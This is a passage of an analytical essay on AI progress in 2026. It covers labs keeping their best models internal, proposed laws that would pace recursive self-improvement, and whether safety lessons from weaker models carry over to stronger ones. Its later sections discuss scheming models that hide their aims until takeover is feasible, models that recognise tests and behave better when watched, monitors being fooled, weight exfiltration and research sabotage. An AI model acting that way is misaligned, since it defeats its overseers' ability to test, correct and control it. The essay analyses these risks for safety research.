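| 1 (no acceleration) | 14.8 | 14.8 months |
| 1.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 months |
| 1.9 | 4 | 2.1 months |

The same measurement of the leader fits a lead of more than a year or a lead of two months. In the last row, the lead shrinks in calendar time because everybody has sped up, as Kokotajlo pointed out.

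There is some evidence that Anthropic is not the only company speeding up. According to OpenAI's own figures, its researchers are using agents heavily. Twelve days after METR's report, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose the test, and Anthropic may have had a better model that it had not released. Still, this result would be unexpected if Anthropic were far ahead of its nearest rival.

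Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up. OpenAI held the top of Epoch AI's index for most of the year before October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead on another index in June 2026. A company that overtakes the leader must improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier's pace never changes. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the same problem about revenue. Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 81 times in early 2026, but once the company has most of the market, it can no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI, and its growth may fall to OpenAI's rate.

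In theory, r affects the gap between companies as well as the speed of each one. Imagine two companies with the same number of chips, each relying entirely on its own AI researchers and its own discoveries. If the leader's software is twice as efficient, it has twice as much research capacity, but it has also used up more of the easy improvements. The leader's efficiency then grows at about 74% of the follower's rate if r = 0.7, at the same rate if r = 1, 12% faster if r = 1.2, and 41% faster if r = 2. So when r is above 1, progress accelerates and the ratio between the two companies' efficiencies widens, although the follower stays the same number of months behind.

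Real companies differ from this pair in ways that can easily outweigh r, such as how many chips they have. Suppose a company spends half its research time on experiments, and AI then makes the other half of the work ten times as fast. If its AI researchers become twice as fast again, its overall speed-up rises only from 1.8 to 1.9. If it instead gets enough chips to run its experiments in half the time, the speed-up rises to 3.3. A severe compute bottleneck therefore helps the company with the most chips more than the company with the best model, which may not be the same company. Having the best model matters much more if the bottleneck is weak.

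Leaks and released models can also pass some of the leader's speed-up on to its rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, part of the leader's advantage comes from knowledge that rivals could copy, and that part lasts only until they get it.

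To find out whether the lead is growing, an evaluator would have to measure several companies in the same way, including their unreleased models. Companies have granted similar access before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR was studying the risk of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), not the companies' relative speed. Existing company figures aren't adequate for this comparison, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses OpenAI's version in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

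The evaluator would give every company's best internal model the same private tasks, with the same software and budget, and record when each model finished training. A single round would only show who was ahead. After several rounds over a year or more, the evaluator could measure how long after the leader each follower reached the same score. If that delay grew from round to round, the leader would be pulling away in clock time, and if it shrank, its rivals would be catching up faster. The evaluator would also need to compare the companies' capabilities on the same date to see whether the ratio between them was growing.

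A widening lead could come from money or talent rather than AI assistance, so an evaluator would need to know each company's spending on compute, its number of researchers and its use of AI agents. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen research teams a new model a few weeks before other teams, then compare how much useful work each group finishes. This would measure how much AI helps researchers without relying on their own estimates.

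METR is now better placed to study this at Anthropic. In October 2026, six METR employees received access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions that can cover certain details of model architecture. To compare Anthropic with its rivals, evaluators would need similar access at those companies over the same months.

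## What changes when the best models are used only inside the company

Most comparisons between AI companies use released models, but a company can work with a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal-external gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best released one, in capability or in months.

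If a company's internal models are far ahead of its released ones, smooth progress and a close race may not prevent a decisive advantage or let us learn from failures, because customers, rivals and governments can respond only to models they know about.

### Why companies hold models back

Some delay before release is useful. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company while staff test and refine them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that to release a model, a company also has to build misuse filters, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It must also train the model in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes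 effort away from building the next model, so Patel expects a company in a close race to do less of it.

Serving the public also takes chips that a company could use to run thousands of AI research agents. If an hour of computing is worth more to the company's own research than any customer will pay for it, the company is better off keeping the model to itself.

Security is a weaker reason to keep a model internal than it seems, because the weights are on the company's computers whether or not it sells access, and thieves can still take them. Secrecy does make the model a less obvious target, and rivals can't copy the outputs of a model they can't use. But AI Frontiers points out that a country trying to reach the frontier would want to steal the newest internal model instead of waiting months for its release.

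Competitive advantage may become the strongest reason to keep the best models inside the company. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes him in *Living One Model Ahead* and takes this as a sign that leading companies are "living in the future". But the evidence is one executive's impression of product schedules, and he had a new model to promote.

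Only some of the delays are public:

- OpenAI had a model in summer 2025 that performed at gold-medal level in the leading mathematics olympiad. At the end of August, AI Frontiers reported that its release was still months away.
- Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026. Four months later it had still not released the model to the public, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.
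- Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November 2026, more than three months after the company finished training it, by The Indian Express' account.
- OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later it announced a mathematical proof from an internal model that it called significantly more capable than Astra.

Governments can lengthen these delays. In mid-2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. By the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, according to an Axios report cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One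 possible compromise was limited access for business, science and mathematics.

Delays of several months between training and release go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. On Epoch AI's index, seven months of progress came to about 3.5 points at the old rate of 6 points a year, and comes to about 8 at the recent rate of 14. So the capability gap between internal and public models can more than double even if delays get no longer. Patel expects the delays to grow as well, but these few cases don't show that they have.

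### Steady growth that looks like a jump

Suppose a company's best internal model improves at a steady 14 points a year. The public sees steps of a little over 2 points if the company releases a new version every two months, and steps of more than 9 if it releases one every eight months. The larger step exceeds the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The company's staff see the model improve slightly every few weeks.

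Anthropic's releases already make its progress look more sudden than it was. As Mowshowitz noted, a single jump at Mythos fits its released models much better than its unreleased ones. If a company kept its best models internal, rivals' releases would show outsiders some of the missing steps, but only if the rivals were close behind and weren't withholding their own best models.

Outsiders who see only the public releases may prepare too late. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which public models are months behind and only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress accelerate sharply. Nobody else knows enough to respond effectively. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but the gap between public and internal models can widen without a technical breakthrough if the company keeps a regular release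 schedule while its internal progress speeds up.

AI Frontiers suggests that society could use the same delay as an "adaptation buffer". For instance, cybersecurity firms could use a model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get one as good. This works only if the company gives the right people early access. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a small group of partners may not be able to replace the public here, since much of what people learn about a model comes from very wide use, and most of society would still be unaware of what it could do.

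### The fast-follower argument

If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a rival might not need to repeat the leader's work. It could pay for access to the leader's latest model and have that model build the next one.

Suppose each generation takes six months to build using the one before, and the leader releases generation 3 on the day it is finished. A rival that subscribes to generation 3 can start on generation 4 that same day, without having paid to develop the first three. With enough chips, it might finish first. Recursive self-improvement would then spread the leader's advantage to rivals, although people usually assume it would secure the leader's position.

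If the leader keeps each generation to itself until it has finished the next, the rival gets generation 3 when the leader has generation 4, and builds its own generation 4 while the leader builds generation 5. However easily the rival can follow, it stays one generation behind unless it makes improvements of its own. Liberty thinks the important question is whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads, and suspects that releasing a model may not close the gap if the company is already using the next one.

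Followers depend on leaders to some extent. Liberty mentions reports that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. But Meta, Google and SpaceX may have good unreleased models too. The example also leaves out papers, departing staff and theft, which would all help the rival, and it exaggerates how much today's models contribute, since people still direct the research.

A leader can also release a model while trying to stop rivals from using it for research. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. If such blocks worked well, the leader could sell its best model and keep most of the research advantage. But the blocks would be hard to enforce, because much AI research looks like ordinary programming and a rival can train its own models on the leader's model's answers to harmless questions.

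Withholding a model can weaken a company's position in the market. In October 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic lost months of sales while its competitors improved their products, but it was using Mythos internally during that time, so its research lead need not have shrunk. Amodei's remark is therefore compatible with Sottiaux's view that an unreleased model was an advantage. Still, a company that withholds its best model for long has to pay for its chips some other way, such as by selling older models or persuading investors to wait.

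### Harm before release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that focus on testing a model just before release. That approach suits cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI system can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

Someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards. Employees could misuse it without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. Or the model could pursue aims its developers didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights to other computers, or persuading or coercing people to help it. METR adds that some of this could happen during training, before staff start using the model. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from sale, but somebody may steal the weights as long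 as the company has them.

Even the tests before release have sometimes been rushed. In 2024 METR got access to OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish evaluating it by 9 September, three days before the launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

One of the two dangers Apollo's report concentrates on is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming system, one that hides its real aims so it can pursue them later, to automate its AI research or even its safety research. Internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's systems, and automating research would give the scheming system further resources. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains why testing the successor it helps build would then be too late. The AI that does the research determines its successor's aims, and a successor capable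 of taking over might also be able to appear safe or escape before release.

The other danger is that a company whose AI improves very fast in private could accumulate economic and political power unnoticed, until it could disrupt democratic institutions. This could happen even if the AI never disobeyed anyone. It resembles Kokotajlo's picture of a corporation that takes over a government, with secrecy as the reason nobody stops it in time.

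METR recommends that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure their current models' weights before developing more powerful ones. It also recommends that they monitor how staff and AI agents use a model, publish their rules for deciding whether to scale up, and protect whistleblowers much better.

Apollo's proposals go further into how the company is organised. It recommends testing models for scheming before internal use and giving people access only according to what they need. One internal team would supervise deployment day to day, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. Companies would also tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, and agree emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail. Apollo intends these measures to overlap because it expects each to have gaps.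 It also acknowledges that outsiders know little about internal deployment, so its report is more useful for identifying what to inspect than for estimating how likely either danger is.

These concerns were mostly hypothetical in 2025. By late 2026, Axios had linked unreleased models to real incidents, including an attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Earlier in 2026, the evaluator METR also placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and look for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

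### What the law requires

Wiblin says that no existing regulation sets out to measure how dangerous a model is while only its developer can use it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. They must also publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model.

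The summaries are confidential, and the law largely lets the company decide how to assess the risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for SB 53 and following another, which is a reason not to expect too much from the paperwork. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for public releases but takes effect only in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market. Its voluntary code of practice commits signatories to managing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the full report to the EU's AI Office is due only when the company is about to market the model. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for a long time without having to submit that report. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal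 texts in the United States and the EU, and found that most could be read as covering more than public release. A regulator or a court would have to turn that reading into a duty.

### A waiting period, with or without release

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would apply directly to internal models. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, which is much of what METR had asked for in 2025. The law would also require outside testing, embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

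Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, though it could use the model for safety work in the meantime. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding, while still allowing companies to use AI for more ordinary research tasks.

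Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but thinks the wait is too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay would be smaller if a company could make many upgrades that each fell short of "significantly greater capabilities". The effect is modest because staff would continue their research with the previous model during the wait.

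Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland's group predicts that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits would add only 12 weeks, even if each one stopped all capability research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

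Patel likes Amodei's waiting period but wants the company to release the model first. On 2 December he proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and needs two months to make it safe for customers. Under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, the company could start using the model for capability research on 1 April, even if nobody outside had seen it. Under Patel's rule, it could release the model on 1 March and start that research on 30 May, but it could never use the model for that research without releasing it.

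Patel argues that requiring companies to release each model publicly before using it for capability research would help developers find alignment problems, alert governments and the public, and keep the leading company from gaining too much power in private. It would also give rivals access to the model before the leader could start that research. To keep foreign competitors from benefiting, he suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. That refusal would also hold back domestic rivals, so the rule might reduce the leader's advantage less than he hopes.

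The main objection to public release is that it spreads dangerous abilities. A user might trick a public model into helping with a biological weapon, and the company's monitoring might miss it. Patel answers that a company with such unreliable safeguards is even less justified in letting the model build its successor. He claims that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

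That is persuasive about monitoring but too strong as a general claim. A model that does exactly what its users ask may be a trustworthy research assistant for a small, vetted staff but very dangerous when millions of strangers can use it. A model that refuses every harmful request might still sabotage research in ways no customer would notice. Under Patel's rule, each month spent on safeguards would also delay the model's use in capability research by a month, which gives the company a strong reason to rush them.

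*Beware delaying public deployment* suggested in mid-2026 that companies should release models capable of automating AI research before using them for it. Its author accepts that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. Keeping the public well behind could also give defenders time to prepare, but this would be expensive and take discipline, and a sudden release later could undo the benefit. The balance may also differ between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biological requests hinders defenders less. The author is far from confident, but would delay a public release only if the company also slowed its development and internal use.

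## Whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones

Releasing each model before using it to build the next gives people more chances to find its faults. That makes the next model safer only if what they learn still applies to it, which is an assumption in step 6 of the reassuring argument. There are good reasons to believe that lessons about many faults carry over, but this is much harder to believe for a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly.

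### The case for learning from each model in turn

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company used to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment, so OpenAI treated its early model GPT-2 with far more caution than its abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld it. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

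The safety argument for iterative deployment is that users find weaknesses a company's own staff would miss, and society gets time to adapt. But OpenAI calls insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also expects that it may have to limit some models to trusted users, or release only the tools a model has developed. Either restriction would reduce what the company learns from deployment.

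Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state the underlying assumption more exactly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they call it "approximate continuity". They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, but assume nothing about the speed of progress in calendar time. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, capabilities could rise sharply that year without breaking the assumption, because research effort would have risen sharply too. Only an acceleration far out of proportion to the inputs would break it.

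The assumption lets DeepMind plan for the next few increases in scale without having to protect against arbitrarily capable AI. For example, it can improve its misuse detection before models become good at hacking, and strengthen its isolated test environments before models can copy their own weights out. The plan can still work despite some surprises, as long as they are rare and confined to narrow skills, and no model goes from complete inability to reliable success in one step. Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergent abilities and found only a few tasks on which models had gone from chance to over 90% correct in one step. In the two cases they describe, training compute increased about tenfold or more in that step.

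If AI speeds up research, human safety teams will have less time to react to each new capability. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will have to speed up safety work too. A change that is sudden in calendar time would then be more gradual relative to the amount of thinking done to prepare for it. AI could speed up writing tests and analysing results, but it would do little to speed up lawmaking.

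The DeepMind plan also covers too little to support the reassuring argument. It deals with AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. Continuity helps DeepMind foresee what models will be able to do, but the plan treats severe harms as a special case because developers can't wait to see one before deciding how to prevent it.

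### Barak's sequence of models

In September 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the fullest case for learning from failures, in a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His main complaint was that the book divides AI into harmless present systems and a lethal superintelligence, with nothing useful in between.

Barak pictures a sequence of models M₁, M₂, M₃, …, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more. At each step, developers have to apply what they learned from the first *n* models to model *n* + 1, so they never have to go straight from stopping a chatbot from giving out drug recipes to preventing a world takeover. Models' tendency to act covertly for their own ends might grow, shrink or stay the same along the sequence, but he expects any change to be gradual. If the tendency is growing, people should see it cause real-world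 harm long before any model can cause a fatal disaster.

He gives hacking as an example. If the length of task that AI can do quadruples every year, models should match one top expert first, then a top hacking team, then the best government agencies, with a noticeable interval between each stage. During those intervals, people would be using AI to defend themselves and to research how to control AI.

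Barak thinks a takeover could come without warning only if several unlikely things were true together. An early model would need to want nothing less than world domination, and to identify so closely with its successors that it was content to wait for one of them to act. It would also have to hide this perfectly, although current AI systems do nothing perfectly. And since several companies each run many copies of their models, at least one copy ought to fail to hide it.

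More copies make detection more likely if their slips are independent. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they have much the same habits. If the model never misbehaves where anybody might notice, developers learn no more from the thousandth copy than from the first. Models from different companies are better evidence, unless the companies trained them so similarly that they share the same blind spots.

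Barak expects that if alignment fails, the harms will grow roughly exponentially, and he thinks people could watch a long series of failures without dealing with their causes. He has also said that a future without competition, in which companies use their models only internally, would be risky. His argument therefore depends on companies continuing to release models at short intervals, which they may stop doing.

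### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the situations before and after an AI becomes able to kill everybody. Before, it also can't resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everybody, because it would succeed. People can learn from failures only before that point, since a failure afterward would kill them. Capabilities may rise smoothly past that point, but Yudkowsky argues that safety methods still have to work in a situation where nobody has been able to test them.

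The book's online supplement illustrates the problem with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour reveals little about whether he would order an army to intimidate parliament once he had one.

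Barak replies that in practice there would be a long line of Bobs with growing responsibilities. One would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and eventually a Bob might be the actual mayor of a town and then run a province. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until the day one became dictator.

This is a much better test than the mock dictatorship, because a real mayor can do real damage, and many corrupt people would give themselves away. But a mayor answers to national courts and police, so each promotion only tests how Bob behaves while somebody can remove him. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what he will do when nobody can. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the same point with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but watching the general while he is too weak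 to stage a coup is an unreliable way to find out what he will do once he can.

One of Yudkowsky's critics objects that two situations can differ without differing in any way that matters, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair objection to the bare claim that the situation is different once a model is able to seize power. Whether the difference matters depends on the model's goals. If it has a hidden goal that seizing power would serve, the chance of success changes what it should do to achieve that goal. Becoming able to seize power need not give a model such a goal, but a more capable model will also find options its developers never thought of, and a flaw that was harmless among the old options may be disastrous among the new ones.

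Developers could try to make a weak model believe that it has a real opportunity to take over. One of Barak's readers gives the example of a model whose estimate of its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when the estimate reaches 23%. It looks harmless for 22 days and then acts. If the company can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is only 18%. The company would probably catch it, but would have taken an 18% risk of disaster to do so. The company would also need to know how to remove the model's motive afterwards, because a model that has only learned to expect tricks will wait longer next time.

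Success with the first dangerous model wouldn't end the problem either, since its successors have to be safe too. If each generation had an independent 5% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of getting through ten generations would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The long-run odds would be good only if the risk fell from one generation to the next, as Barak hopes it will with experience.

### Whether there is one critical attempt

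Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, and Max Harms of MIRI debated whether gradual progress gives people more than one attempt. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks the book's case for certain doom depends on a radical break between present AI and superintelligence, and that the book never defends this assumption. She also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to take almost no time to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has been between the two for quite a while.

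Harms replies that people would have only one attempt even if progress were slow. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected just in time for one attempt to deflect it. People know a great deal about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but if they miss, everyone dies. Weaker AI systems likewise give researchers practice on related and probably easier problems. A weak system's failed takeover attempt would provide useful information, but not experience with a system that could have succeeded.

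Collier answers that this is true by definition of a misaligned superintelligence that can take over the world, but that a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to. Taking over the world involves practical problems that intelligence alone may not solve. For instance, biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would take many slow rounds of real experiments. There could be a wide range of ability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

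Collier's reply makes it more plausible that the dangerous threshold is high and depends on the world's defences, but it doesn't establish that people would learn what they need before reaching it. She claims only that there is a strong argument that humanity might be fine because progress will be gradual, and she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is "unacceptably high" instead of certain.

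They also disagree about Sable, the book's fictional AI, which thinks for 16 hours overnight using a new method and ends up with concepts its monitors can't follow. Collier considers this a sudden break, even though the book doesn't call it one. Barak doubts that a safety technique would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run. Harms says the story deliberately leaves out any intelligence explosion until after the takeover, to show that the book's argument doesn't need one. A commenter adds that real models have also made several technical advances in a single generation. That is a reasonable defence of the story's technology, but a monitor could also fail over several months of ordinary upgrades. For example, a monitor that takes every sentence literally would miss what a model meant once the model had gradually learned sarcasm.

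One commenter rejects the idea of a critical attempt. He expects successive AI systems to take on more responsibility, as generations of genetically enhanced people might, with no single system that everyone has to get right. Another replies that people could then pass the point of no return without noticing, because they would lose the ability to change course well before AI was visibly in charge. Losing control gradually gives people more time to correct mistakes, but no obvious moment to insist on doing so.

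### When models can hide before they can win

A reply to Barak frames the disagreement in terms of two levels of capability. Above level X, a scheming model can reliably hide its aims until it has a good chance of success. At level Y, takeover becomes feasible. If Y is far above X, researchers can catch and study only schemers below X, and what they learn has to hold for models all the way up to Y.

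Suppose each new model scores 10 points higher than the last on some scale of capability, takeover becomes possible at 100 points, and all the models are schemers.

| Level X, where hiding becomes reliable | What developers see | How far the lessons must stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Models up to 50 sometimes give themselves away; 60, 70, 80 and 90 all look clean | From 50 to 100 |
| 95 | Models up to 90 sometimes give themselves away | From 90 to 100 |
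| 125 | Models up to 120 sometimes give themselves away, including three that could take over | No stretch to 100, but a slip there may be fatal |

The top row is the dangerous case. Developers find scheming in the model at 50, change the training, and then see four clean models in a row, as they would if the new training had cured the problem. Smoother progress doesn't help much here. With steps of five points instead of ten, developers would have twice as many models to study below X, but every model between 55 and 100 would still look clean.

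When X is just below Y, the lessons have to carry over only to slightly stronger models, and Barak's view is close to right. But nobody knows where either level is, and one unusually large increase in capability could pass both. When X is above Y, developers get evidence from models that are already dangerous. This evidence is excellent for learning about scheming, provided that developers catch the model before it does anything irreversible.

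Both levels can change. Better monitoring raises X, because a model needs more skill to fool it. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens raise Y. Raising Y makes the world safer for longer, but if X stays at 55, more models will fall between the two levels, where they look safe whether or not they are. Handing more of the economy to AI lowers Y, because a model that already runs a power grid doesn't need the skill to break into it.

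Above X, a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. If their test catches 90% of schemers, passing it lowers that chance to about 2%. If it catches only 10%, passing lowers the chance to about 18%. Ten more tests with the same weakness may add almost nothing, because a model that can recognize one as a test can probably recognize the others.

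The example also assumes that schemers are patient, which depends on whether they expect later models to share their aims. A model with a 10% chance of taking over now might soon be replaced by one with an 80% chance. If it is sure that its successor wants the same things, it should wait. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, waiting gives it an 8% chance of getting what it wants, so it does slightly better by acting now. Distrust between generations would therefore produce the failed attempts Barak expects. Researchers could encourage such distrust by training schemers with conflicting aims, which might take risks or confess in exchange for a deal.

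The X and Y example is relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, according to its author, who thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming to some extent in advance. The main worries are that schemers actively resist study, that researchers may have very little time, and that there may be few distinct models to learn from. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expects to get useful insights from present models, even if the insight is that the problem gets worse with scale.

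Kokotajlo agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but objects that it will be too fast for an AI to scheme against its company, seize a data center or win over the leadership, and then be caught before another AI succeeds. If such incidents did happen, especially repeatedly, he would accept that people had several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength.

### What happens when models recognise a test

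Researchers can partly test whether current models are becoming able to hide their aims. They can't measure how well a model hides aims they don't know about, but they can check whether it behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Since 2025, they have found that frontier models often do.

Barak co-wrote a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming in AI models. The researchers trained models not to act covertly, and covert actions became much rarer. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. One of Barak's co-authors disputes his claim that failed alignment would lead to visibly growing harm. The co-author expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against whatever misbehaviour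 they find. This will look like progress whether or not the underlying problem has been solved.

Barak was cautiously optimistic partly because of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic presented as both its most capable and its best-aligned model. But according to Anthropic's own safety report, Sonnet 4.5 often commented that it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition. In early 2026, Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in a preliminary look at Claude Opus 4.6, but the model recognised tests so often that Apollo didn't think it could conclude much without a lot more work.

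These results show that test scores can make a model look better behaved than it would be in ordinary use, and that the error may grow as models improve. A model that scores well on one test may also not do well on another, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. But the results are far from showing that models are waiting for a chance to seize power. A model may treat an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a piece of fiction, and behaving better when watched doesn't require a hidden plan, since most people drive more carefully past a speed camera.

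Developers can make the problem worse by training a model on the output of their monitors. Shah and colleagues warn that the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They suggest keeping some monitoring out of training, and treating the model as an untrusted insider with limited access to important systems. These limits can contain a scheming model even if nobody has identified it, at least while it isn't capable enough to get around them.

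### Irrelevant or insufficient

Collier reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that studying present AI can teach us nothing about superintelligence. Harms and Bensinger say this is a misreading, and that present work is relevant but insufficient. The philosopher William MacAskill accepts the correction but asks how anyone can be confident that present work is insufficient. By the time superintelligence is near, researchers may have help from AI almost as capable as they are, and extra time gained by restricting their models or making deals with misaligned ones. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and wants to pursue every measure that helps a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

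Bensinger answers that a slower takeoff is safer only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is safer than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He assumes what he needs to prove, because the comparison leaves out any possibility of stopping before the edge. He has a better argument against MacAskill's suggestion that developers could make misaligned models safe by making them averse to risk. Seizing power is risky for a weak model, but for a strong one it may be riskier to leave people in charge, since they might build a rival or change its goals. Risk aversion could therefore lead a model to behave well in every early test and take over later.

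The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. MacAskill also expects automated research to compress three to five years of progress into one, and considers much larger accelerations a serious possibility. If nobody can say whether the lessons will carry over, it is reasonable to keep collecting them without relying on them.

OpenAI's plan for the later stages is to use AI itself to align superintelligence, though OpenAI says this is "not yet proven". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, criticises the plan for moving towards two unknown thresholds at once: the capability an AI needs to solve the alignment problem, and the capability it needs to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows how far apart these thresholds are, or whether they are meaningfully different.

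If AI can do most of the necessary safety research before it reaches X, the level at which it can reliably hide its aims, developers can check whether it is sabotaging the work. If it becomes that useful only above X, they will have to rely on research from models that may be deceiving them. They might still catch sabotage by checking the research itself, in areas where checking a result is much easier than producing it.

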